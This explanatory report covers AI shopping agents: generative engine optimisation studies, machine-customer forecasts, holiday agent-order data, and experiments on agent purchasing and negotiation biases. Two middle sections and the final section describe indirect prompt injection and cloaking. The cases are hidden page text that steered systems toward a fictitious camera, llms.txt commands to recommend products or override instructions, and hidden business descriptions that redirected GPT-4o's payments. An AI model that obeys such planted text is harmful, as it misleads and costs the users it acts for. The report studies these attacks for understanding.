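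OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT opened in September 2025 and closed within six months. According to Activant Capital, OpenAI cited a lack of flexibility and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' sites. Those retailers therefore still need pages people can use.

### Writing to be cited

Publishers and shops also rewrite their ordinary pages, hoping AI systems will quote them. Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice generative engine optimisation (GEO) in 2023 and ran the first experiment on it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes the experiment. For each of 10,000 queries, Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results, then rewrote one of the five in nine ways. Adding quotations worked best, raising the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, counting text near the top more heavily.

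Based on this relative gain of about 41%, marketers promised up to 40% more visibility in ChatGPT. But the experiment didn't record clicks, and it couldn't show whether a search would have found the page, because the model had already received it. The five shares also had to add up to 100%, so any gain for one page was a loss for the others.

Later tests were mostly discouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most methods largely ineffective, with gains that shrank as more pages used them. Only three of its 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement. In *Think Before Writing* (2026), standard rewrites reduced a page's visibility in answers by the model Qwen-plus from 5.2% to between 2.75% and 3.72%. A more elaborate method, which plans a page's features before changing its wording, nearly doubled visibility on Google's Gemini.

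A rewrite can succeed in the laboratory and fail on the web because a citation depends on several steps:

chance of citation = chance that the assistant searches × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer cites a page it has found

In one audit that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT searched the web in only about 42% of runs. If, for illustration, a search finds the kettle reviewer's page 10% of the time and the answer then cites it 30% of the time, her overall chance of being cited is 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 1.26%. A rewrite that raises the page's chance of being cited once found to 36%, but lowers its chance of being found to 8%, reduces the overall chance to 1.21%. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test that included the search stage, found that optimising the body text of pages made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and cut final citations by 6%.

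Evidence that optimisation brings more visitors is thinner still. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some of its pages, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that optimisation had multiplied visits by 1.82, though a cautious check could not rule out chance. Whatever works may stop working when the model behind the assistant changes, so *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) advises publishers to test again after each change.

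Whether GEO makes pages worse for people depends on the method. Direct answers, explicit prices and recent dates all seem to help with AI systems, and human readers would welcome them too. But in one experiment, when pages conflicted, a close match to the question influenced models more than signs of credibility such as scientific references. The 2023 experiment didn't require added statistics to be true, so a made-up figure could win citations while misleading readers. In *Think Before Writing*, the lowest score for ease of understanding on Gemini was 74.5, compared with 75.6 for the original pages. That is a tiny loss, and such scores come largely from software, so they are weak evidence of what readers would think.

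### Text that people don't see

A site owner can put text in a page's code that browsers don't display but programs still read. If the text contains instructions, an AI model may follow them, because it receives its user's request and the page's contents as one stream of words. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Martinez describes a study in which text designed to manipulate preferences led commercial systems to recommend a fictitious camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34%. The products have changed since then.

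Malicious instructions seem rare in the formats that researchers have searched. Common Crawl searched its 584,107 llms.txt files and found 102 with promotional commands, such as to always recommend the owner's product. It found only four genuine attempts to override a model's instructions, including one to make the model become a catgirl. The search relied on lists of phrases, so it will have missed some cases.

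Each web page of Cloudflare's documentation contains a hidden note that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent" and directs the agent to the Markdown version. Martinez proposes four tests to separate optimisation from manipulation: the facts stay true, the evidence is genuine, the text informs the user without giving the model hidden orders, and the author discloses any commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly. Cloudflare's note fails the third test, but it leads to the same documentation in a format that takes less processing. I think where the instruction leads matters more to the user than whether it is hidden.

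### Comparing what people and agents receive

The most direct way to check whether a site serves agents different content from what it serves people is to request the same page at the same moment as a person's browser and as an agent, then compare the results. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, did this for 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Their program sent otherwise identical requests under different names, including Chrome, ChatGPT-User and an invented research bot. Because pages also change as headlines and advertisements rotate, they fetched each page three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than that normal variation.

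| Name on the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again, as a control | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Websites refused machine readers far more often than they altered pages for them. Many of the refusals seem to target impostors, since Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to the imitation Claude-User. Refusals still affect users, because AI models given only a refusal notice nearly always produced answers that differed materially from those based on the real page.

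Most alterations weren't specific to AI, because many of them also affected the invented bot. Only four sites sent AI systems text that was addressed to them and that browsers didn't receive. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored copy, which it didn't send to browsers or to requests in Googlebot's name. The page's code labelled the copy as advertising, but a person who read only the assistant's answer might never learn that. The bank presumably still hoped to reach a human customer.

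Openly published instructions were more common. About 70 sites used llms.txt to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such instructions made models more likely to answer as instructed, even when the models had been warned not to trust text from the web.

The comparison covered text on public pages and skipped logins and shopping carts, so it would have missed a higher price shown only to agents at checkout. It also can't detect a change that affects the browser and the agent equally. If the shop drops its quiet kettle, both receive the same pages without it.

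## Are machine customers arriving as forecast?

Shops now publish catalogues for agents to read, and payment companies have built ways for agents to pay. Gartner (2023), a research and advisory company, expected purchases by machines to eventually become more significant than the arrival of online shopping. It calls these buyers "machine customers", meaning anything nonhuman that pays for goods or services.

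### Printers and holiday bookers in one category

Two Gartner analysts, Don Scheibenreif and Mark Raskino, set out the idea in their 2023 book *When Machines Become Customers*. They describe three phases, in which the owner leaves progressively more to the machine. A "bound" customer follows people's rules within a prescribed system. Their examples are Tesla's cars, Amazon's reordering service Dash Replenishment, and HP Instant Ink, through which a printer orders its own ink. An "adaptable" customer still works under people's rules but makes its own choices in selected tasks, as share-trading programs do. An "autonomous" customer has wide discretion and handles most steps of a purchase.

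The phases work better as a scale of how much discretion the machine has than as a history, because programs traded shares long before printers ordered ink. Most shopping agents today would count as adaptable customers. Activant Capital describes an app called Allowance, whose users set up agents to buy from any website within limits on price, merchant and time.

Putting a printer that orders its own ink in the same category as an agent that picks a holiday is reasonable for a company measuring how much of its income arrives without a person at the checkout. The category is much less useful for finding out who steers the market. The printer's owner chose HP once, and the printer has ordered from HP ever since, so a rival with better ink can't win the order. An agent told to find a week in the sun can compare dozens of hotels and book a different one next year. Although the printer has almost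 no discretion, it may leave its owner with less influence over sellers than the holiday agent does. The risk with the holiday agent is that it misjudges what its user would enjoy.

Scheibenreif supports the forecast with a count of 9.7 billion connected devices, including surveillance cameras, smart lights and tablets, any of which "could become a customer". These are machines that might one day buy something, but very few smart lights, for example, have done so.

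### What the forecasts measure

Gartner's best-known forecasts concern three different quantities. The company predicted that machine customers would make a fifth of inbound customer-service contacts by 2026. It also predicted that by 2027 half the people in advanced economies "will have AI personal assistants working for them every day". The most quoted figure, up to 20% of revenue from machine customers by 2030, is what chief executives told Gartner they believed.

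Later forecasts come closer to measuring purchases. The vendor commercetools, which sells software to online shops, has collected several, including a newer one from Gartner and others from the banks Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan and the market researcher Juniper Research.

| Forecaster | What is to happen | By |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Machine customers make 20% of inbound service contacts | 2026 |
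| Gartner | Half of people in advanced economies have AI assistants working for them daily | 2027 |
| Chief executives, reported by Gartner | Machine customers provide up to 20% of revenue | 2030 |
| Gartner | 20% of digital commerce transactions go through AI platforms | 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | Agents drive 10% to 20% of US online sales | 2030 |
| J.P. Morgan | Agents account for up to 25% of US online sales | 2030 |
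| Juniper Research | Agents' purchases reach $8 billion worldwide, then $3.5 trillion | 2026, then 2031 |

An assistant can make service contacts and work for someone every day without buying anything. Gartner's forecast for AI platforms includes checkouts inside an assistant, where a person may have chosen the product and placed the order. A forecast of "up to 20%" would also be correct if the share were 1%.

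Juniper's forecast assumes the largest change in behaviour. It expects users to grow from just under 300 million to about 1.3 billion, and average spending would rise from about $27 to about $2,700 per user a year. People who now let an agent make a small purchase would have to let it buy most of what they order online.

### What agents bought in late November

The four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, gave the first good evidence of how agents shop on a large scale. Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) counts only orders that agents placed themselves, at shops whose orders the company screens for fraud. From 26 to 30 November, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season. Their average order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly.

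A minority of expensive purchases raises the agents' average order value. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 72% of agents' orders were under $200 and 4% were over $1,000. Travel orders averaged $509. But agents' food-delivery orders averaged $119, also more than the $98 average for direct purchases of all kinds, so flights and hotels probably don't explain the whole difference.

Meta's assistant Muse, which the company introduced in September, placed 53% of agents' orders in the last full week of November. xAI's Grok placed 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Muse and Grok order through a shop's ordinary pages, filling the cart and typing in the address as a person would. ChatGPT and Google's agent mostly use protocols that let them order without opening those pages.

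Muse's arrival shifted most agents' orders from protocols to shops' own pages. On Forter's network, the share of agents' orders that went through a protocol fell from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November. Protocol orders still grew, because agents' total orders rose about 16-fold over roughly the same period. For every 100 orders agents placed in early September, 85 went through protocols and 15 through shops' own pages. By late November, those numbers had grown to about 320 and 1,280. For now, the growth of agents gives retailers a reason to keep the pages that people use.

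Stripe's figures, published in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026), cover purchases through Stripe's digital wallet, Link, that a user told an agent to complete. In early and mid-November, flights, hotels and other travel made up over 40% of the spending. On Black Friday, retail goods made up 63%, and total spending was almost double that of the Friday before. Electronics' share of spending peaked on Thanksgiving, which Stripe attributes to sellers starting their discounts early.

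Agents' spending followed the American holiday calendar. When people went from booking trips home to wanting discounted televisions, agents' spending shifted within days. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if machines were trading only with one another.

Of people who had bought once through an agent, 56% did so again, and of those who had bought nine times, 78% made a tenth purchase. The second group consists of enthusiasts, so its higher rate doesn't prove that using agents makes people more likely to keep using them. Still, the repeat purchases are modest evidence that buyers got roughly what they wanted.

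None of these figures shows whether the person or the agent picked the product. If one person sends an agent a link to a particular kettle and another asks for any decent kettle, each purchase counts as one agent-placed order, but only the second person let the agent choose the model.

### One order in 250, or one in 6,150?

Published estimates of agents' share of all online orders differ by a factor of about 25. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Black Friday, puts it at one order in 250 (0.4%) and 0.2% of order value. Its summary attributes both figures to Forter. Manic's *AI Was Everywhere On Black Friday 2026, Except At The Checkout* (2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150.

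Huxiu says agents accounted for 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value, but these percentages don't fit Forter's own order sizes. Forter's averages are $218 for an agent's order and about $98 for other orders, so 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of the value, more than four times Huxiu's figure. The 0.2% may come from mixing two companies' data. Forter approved $9.9 billion of purchases over the five days, and 0.2% of that is $19.8 million, almost exactly the $20 million in agents' purchases that Stripe recorded. The match could also be a coincidence.

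*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites the $20 million figure from a New York Times report. Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same shopping weekend a year earlier, so agents' purchases equaled about 1/2,000 of that total.

Manic's figure can be reproduced almost exactly from three published numbers: Stripe's $20 million, the average of $248 for agents' purchases through Link, and the $48.6 billion that Americans spent online from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Forter's average of $98 converts that last sum into orders:

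agents' orders = $20 million / $248 ≈ 80,600

all orders = $48.6 billion / $98 ≈ 496 million

496 million / 80,600 ≈ 6,150

If this is where the estimate comes from, it is too low for two reasons. First, the total covers five days, but Stripe's figure covers only four. With Thanksgiving's $7.1 billion taken out of the total, agents placed about one order in 5,250. Second, Link doesn't handle every agent's purchases. Muse, Grok and an assistant called Instinct buy through it, but OpenAI wasn't yet using it for agents' purchases in October, according to Konrad (2026), in *Data*. Muse, Grok and Instinct account for about 71% of agents' spending on Forter's network. If their share is the same elsewhere and Link handles all their purchases, agents spent about $28 million in total and placed one order in 3,700.

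That still leaves a 15-fold gap. If 0.4% applied to all of Forter's network, agents would have placed about 400,000 orders there, worth roughly $88 million, which is three times the $28 million estimated for all agents everywhere. So the 0.4% probably covers a narrower group, perhaps the shops that already receive agents' orders, or includes many purchases that Link never handles. The true share for the whole market is probably closer to one in several thousand.

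Merchants can't easily tell from their own records whether machine customers are arriving as forecast. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently track an AI-driven visit through to a purchase. The best figures therefore come from companies that process payments or check for fraud. These companies also sell services for purchases made by AI agents.

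### How a 197-fold rise can leave a tiny share

Growth rates and shares are connected by a simple rule:

new share = old share × growth in agents' orders / growth in all orders

Suppose a group of shops had a million orders last year, and agents placed 24 of them. A 197-fold rise brings that to about 4,730. If all orders grew by 19%, as the value of purchases on Forter's network did, the shops now have 1.19 million orders, and agents' share is 0.4%. People's orders rose by about 185,000 over the year, nearly forty times the increase in agents' orders. If agents' current share is instead one in 3,700, the same 197-fold rise means they placed only one or two of last year's million orders.

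Stripe's figures also start from a small base. Spending through agents on Link reached 115 times its 1 September level, a rate of more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day. That puts spending on 1 September, before Muse existed, at something like $24,000 a day, or about 100 purchases at October's average of $235. Stripe's figure of $20 million over four days implies a somewhat higher starting point, nearer 200 purchases a day.

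Forter's 16-fold growth in 90 days can't continue for long. At that rate, agents' share would rise from 0.4% to 6.4% after another 90 days and exceed 100% after 180, at the end of May 2027. Huxiu points out that a low base, new products and better detection inflate growth rates. Muse's growth may also depend on Meta's willingness to pay for it. Landymore reports that the service is free and that Meta hopes transaction fees will cover its running costs.

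The forecasts for 2030 could still come true, even though agents' share is tiny now. To get from 0.4% to 20% in four years, their share would have to grow 2.7-fold each year, and from one in 3,700 it would have to grow about 5.2-fold. Both rates are far slower than this year's growth. The outcome depends on how quickly growth slows once the early adopters have joined, and we can't tell that from three months of data from a new product. At the end of November, 41% of the people buying through agents on Link were doing so for the first time.

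### People who click through from an assistant

AI-referred visits are much more common than agent-placed orders. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that these visits rose by 91% in a year.

| On Cyber Monday, AI-referred visitors | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more time browsing | 36% | 94% |
| Viewed more pages per visit | 2% | 47% |
| Were less likely to leave at once | 29% | 51% |
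| Were more likely to buy | 17% | 72% |
| Brought in more revenue per visit | 35% | 103% |

Visitors referred by an AI assistant look at 47% more pages than other visitors, which suggests the assistant hasn't already made the decision for them. Most of them also leave without buying, even though their purchase rate is 72% higher. If 30 in 1,000 ordinary visits end in a purchase, about 52 in 1,000 AI-referred visits do. In the other 948, the person looked at what the assistant had suggested and didn't buy it on that visit.

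The higher rate of buying doesn't prove that assistants match people with products well, because someone who has already asked about noise, capacity and price is probably closer to buying than someone who followed an advertisement on social media. The figures for 2025 were much lower, so either the assistants improved or people began to use them later in their shopping. Adobe's comparison isn't enough to determine which. Some of the longer visits might come from agents running in AI browsers, although Adobe describes its measure as consumers clicking a link.

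Growth in these visits has already slowed. They rose 14.7-fold over two years but 1.9-fold in the second year, so they rose about 7.7-fold in the first.

Even so, AI assistants provide less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). At about twice the usual revenue per visit, 1% of visits would bring in 2% of online sales, or roughly $310 million on Cyber Monday, more than ten times the $28 million that agents may have spent over all four days.

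Surveys produce still higher figures because they count any use of AI on the way to a purchase. By one measure in The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI.

| What the measure counts | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Black Friday shoppers who used AI to choose | More than half | Manic |
| Shoppers who started their Cyber Week shopping with AI | One in five | The Agile Brand Guide |
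| Share of retailers' web traffic from AI assistants | Under 1% | Wahba |
| Share of online orders placed by agents, high estimate | 0.4% | Huxiu |
| Share of online orders placed by agents, low estimate | 0.016% | Manic |

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Black Friday 2026* found that AI influenced people's choice of store more than their choice of product. A shopper might choose a particular kettle herself, for example, and let an assistant decide where to buy it. The kettle's maker would then have to appeal to her, while the shop would have to meet the assistant's selection criteria.

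Retailers' own shopping assistants may be the largest commercial success so far. The consultancy Kearney, cited by Wahba, credits Amazon's assistant with $12 billion in additional sales last year. Shoppers may find the assistant helpful, but it acts on Amazon's behalf.

### Who gets the credit card

People are much more willing to take advice from AI than to let it pay. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Answers depend heavily on the question, since people can be willing to try a service in principle without being ready to give it their card number. In July, FinWave Japan reported a consumer survey by the company Mercart in which 86% were willing to use an AI purchasing service, though only about half knew the concept.

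Companies that would profit from agents' payments have noticed the same split. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that the company was seeing AI adopted for shopping. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) likewise concludes that AI takes the first step while consumers "keep the buy button". It also found that, among people who shopped with AI, those who followed it to a retailer new to them spent more on AI-assisted purchases over three months than the others did.

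Huxiu's explanation is that online shops have already made paying easy, so an agent that presses the button saves perhaps a minute, while choosing a computer or planning a trip can take hours. People can get most of the benefit by delegating the research and paying themselves. On this view, agents should be most useful for expensive, complicated purchases, which fits the large share of travel and electronics in Stripe's data. J.P. Morgan instead expects most agent purchases in 2030 to be recurring and low-risk, such as groceries and subscriptions. Both could be right at different times if people first try agents on purchases that take a lot of work and later trust them with routine ones.

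Some people also enjoy shopping. According to a Huxiu article, tens of millions of people browse the Chinese site Taobao every evening without buying anything. An agent that browsed faster wouldn't benefit them.

There is also some reason to distrust agents, since Wahba reports a Visa test in which only 57% of agents' shopping trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion.

The low share also reflects limits on what agents can buy. Activant Capital notes that Perplexity's Instant Buy works only for American customers and for merchants that use PayPal's checkout. Flagship Advisory Partners, a payments consultancy, reviewed the same 80 large American and European merchants in the winter and again in August 2026, and found that no more of them had declared support for payments by autonomous agents. Shops that block automated browsers turn away some agents acting for customers, which is why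 Forter advises against blanket blocking. If more shops accepted agents, agents' share could rise without any change in what people want.

ChatGPT's history shows how uncertain the companies are. Even after OpenAI closed its built-in checkout, ChatGPT placed a quarter of agents' orders on Forter's network between September and November 2026, through the Agentic Commerce Protocol. In November OpenAI introduced Wallet, which lets agents pay with American Express, Visa and Mastercard cards within limits the customer sets, so it clearly hadn't given up on the idea that agents would pay.

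Shopping may not be unusual in this respect. PitchBook, which compiles data on private companies, estimates that agents handle about 1% of the work that could be delegated to them. The estimate covers much more than shopping and depends on what counts as delegable, but it suggests that a large gap between what agents could do and what people give them is normal at this stage.

### Purchases by businesses

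A business has more reason than a household to let software do its buying, because staff time costs money and few people enjoy routine purchases such as printer toner. Business purchases are also the first place one would look for machines dealing with machines, but the evidence is thin. Konrad reports that Link serves about 200 agents, including work-focused ones such as Skydive and Town, but the published breakdown of Link's spending has no separate figure for businesses.

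The infrastructure for such purchases exists. According to Forrester, a research company, Stripe and a company called Tempo introduced a payment standard in March 2026 that lets agents pay without a person involved. One of Stripe's examples is an agent that pays for web access each time it makes a request. Visa announced on 18 March that it would support the standard for card payments. These payments are fractions of a cent or a few cents each, so they could become very numerous but add up to little money. Counting transactions would then exaggerate agents' part in the economy, much as counting page requests does.

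It would also be weak evidence of who is in charge. If a company's agent pays two cents for a weather report to plan deliveries, it does so because the company wanted the deliveries planned. It would be more worrying if the weather service's revenue came mainly from agents whose own customers are agents. The figures from Link and Forter would not distinguish the two cases.

### The forecasts that have fallen due

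Gartner forecast that machines would make a fifth of customer service contacts by the end of December 2026. Forter, Stripe and Adobe count orders and visits, not service contacts, so their data can't test this directly. If AI agents place at most one online order in 250, they are unlikely to make one service contact in five. But if a printer's automatic message about a paper jam counts as a contact, machines may have passed a fifth long ago. The forecast looks wrong for AI agents, and it can't be settled for machines in general without a narrower definition of a contact.

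Juniper's forecast of $8 billion for 2026 looks too high, at least for purchases that agents complete themselves. Agent purchases through Link reached a rate of just over $1 billion a year only in late November. A full year at that rate would be about an eighth of Juniper's total, and the assistants that use Link make up most of the agent market that Forter observes. The forecast could still be right if Juniper counts purchases in which AI only helped, or if agents elsewhere, such as in China, buy far more than those on American networks.

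The forecast is that half the people in advanced economies will have assistants working for them daily by 2027. Its accuracy depends on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, and on what counts as working for someone. Asking a chatbot a question each morning might count, but having an agent run errands every day would be a much higher bar. Wahba's 54% doesn't help test the forecast, since it includes anyone who has used AI for a single shopping task.

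Gartner's definition of machine customers includes automatic reordering, so a company that gets 20% of its revenue from them in 2030 could easily be mistaken for one whose buyers are AI agents choosing products. A printer company that sells most of its ink through automatic reordering could report that share today without using any such agents.

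## What do AI agents choose when they act for people?

AI agents still place very few online orders, but whether people still steer the web depends more on what agents choose than on how often they buy. Suppose a woman asks an agent for a good kettle. If it buys the one she would have chosen after an afternoon of reading reviews, her preferences still influence the market, even though she never looked at the options. If it picks whichever kettle is in the top row of the page, kettle makers will compete for the top row. Sellers cater to whatever wins orders, so a bias that most agents share could eventually shape the products they sell.

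People often can't say what they want, which makes it hard to check whether an agent chose well for them. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house, where the owner cares mostly about price and speed, with buying one, where location, schools, layout and much else all matter. Even a short description can still be useful. In an experiment they cite, a paid online worker wrote of liking puzzles and refusing to record audio. A language model could use that to rank the available tasks, and could reasonably guess that the worker wouldn't want to record video either. Better models should misread such descriptions less often, but they can't be relied on to infer a preference that the person left out.

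Most researchers avoid this problem by offering agents a choice with a clearly right answer, such as identical products at different prices, or by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the choice changes.

### Position, badges and price

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash bought one product from the page for someone who had given no particular requirements. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product and varied the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges at random, so differences in what the agents bought must come from those changes.

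Their statistical model multiplies the odds of a purchase by a fixed factor for each feature:

new odds = old odds × e^β

For Claude Sonnet 4, β for the top row is 1.224, which multiplies the odds of purchase by 3.4. A product that the agent would buy 10% of the time in the bottom row has odds of 1 to 9. Moving it to the top row raises the odds to 3.4 to 9, or a 27% chance of purchase. The table applies the same method to other changes.

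| Change to a product with a 10% chance of purchase | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller in the top row could charge roughly twice as much as one in the bottom row and sell equally often. With Gemini, the seller in the top row could charge only 17% more. The models also favoured different columns, so no spot on the page was best for all three. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effects persisted when the agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a page, so protocols that let agents shop without a storefront probably won't remove them.

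The agents responded more sensibly to price. A 1% price rise cut a small product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers. But the agents sometimes failed very easy tests. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time.

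The strong effect of ratings mostly helps people keep their influence. A rating summarises what earlier buyers thought of a product after using it, so it gives an agent access to human experience it cannot gain itself. This works only as long as buyers keep rating what their agents buy and the ratings are honest.

Position bias evidently depends on the task as well as the model, because a second experiment found much less of it in two of the same models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which agents chose from three identical businesses listed in varying order. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each place on the list about equally often. This may be because agents in this market could question the businesses before deciding, while those in the mock shop had to decide from a single look.

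### What a sentence is worth

A seller can always change its wording, even when it can't get the top row. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much particular sentences are worth to a seller. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time.

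For GPT-4o, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so the model took some account of relevance. A warning that only a few were left offset 1.6%. Claude Sonnet responded much less to the first two claims, which each offset less than 2%.

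Some of this is reasonable, because if 10,000 people really chose the headphones, that is evidence that the headphones are good. But GPT-4o also accepted a 22% higher price when it read that nine out of ten buyers keep a product than when it read that one in ten returns it. The two wordings contain the same information, so evidence of quality can't explain the difference. Llama 3.3 70B accepted no premium for the first wording, so this isn't an unavoidable fault of language models.

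Sellers can use AI to find wording that makes agents more likely to choose their products. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product's description and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

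AI models may also prefer a seller's text simply because an AI model wrote it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a person and others by five language models. The same five models then chose between a human and an AI description, seeing each pair in both orders. For products, they chose the AI text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

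An earlier version, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), warned of implicit discrimination "against humans in general". A human shop owner can easily remedy this by having a model rewrite the product description. Sellers who don't know to do this lose out, as do people selling their own writing. Buyers also lose if sellers shift effort from the product to its description.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the 21,828 valid choices from the same experiment to test whether each model favours its own writing. A model's own text did only 1.9 points better than the text's general appeal would predict. That difference could easily be chance, though the test would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. The models mostly liked the same texts, so a seller could write one description to suit them all. Where the records showed which text came first, order alone typically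 decided about 40% of the pairs.

### First offers and weaker negotiators

Once sellers have agents too, an offer can depend on a conversation. Bansal and colleagues simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, in which each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met a list of requirements at the lowest price. They scored each purchase with a formula:

customer's benefit = value × fit − price

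Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit when the search showed agents the three best-matching businesses.

But agents rarely waited to compare offers. The first offer to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third almost never won. This harms customers only when a better offer is on its way, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of cooking well. Longer lists of search results also made choices worse. When agents got 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of their early offers.

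First offers matter in bargaining too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a seller who opened at $550 for a camera generally got more than one who opened at $520, and buyers paid less if they named a price first. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, although the rules didn't require this.

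People can lose money when their agent bargains against a stronger one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, than when DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, played both sides. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the houses.

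Agents also made mistakes that had little to do with their opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 12% of cases, compared with under 3% for the stronger models. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and several weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price after revealing their budget. The average discount was nearly nine points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap probably exists because a buyer with very little money can only buy at a low price.

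Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the experiment with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees, who exchanged the goods afterwards. In parallel trial markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, while others had Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

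People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even, compared with 4.05 for everyone else. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. This weakens one safeguard of delegation, because people can leave a bad agent only if they can tell it is bad. Participants were otherwise pleased, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

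### Which biases have shrunk?

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o missed it more than 25% of the time, while GPT-4.1 failed on small price differences 9% of the time. The latest models that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never ignored an instruction about budget, brand or colour.

Agents have also become harder to manipulate. In the Magentic Marketplace, hidden instructions in a business's description often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by hidden instructions, fake awards and invented reviews. A bias in how much models say they trust human experts compared with algorithms has also mostly disappeared. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated its tests on six newer models, and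 only GPT-5 reported significantly different trust in the two, favouring algorithms. The trust that models report may not match the choices they make.

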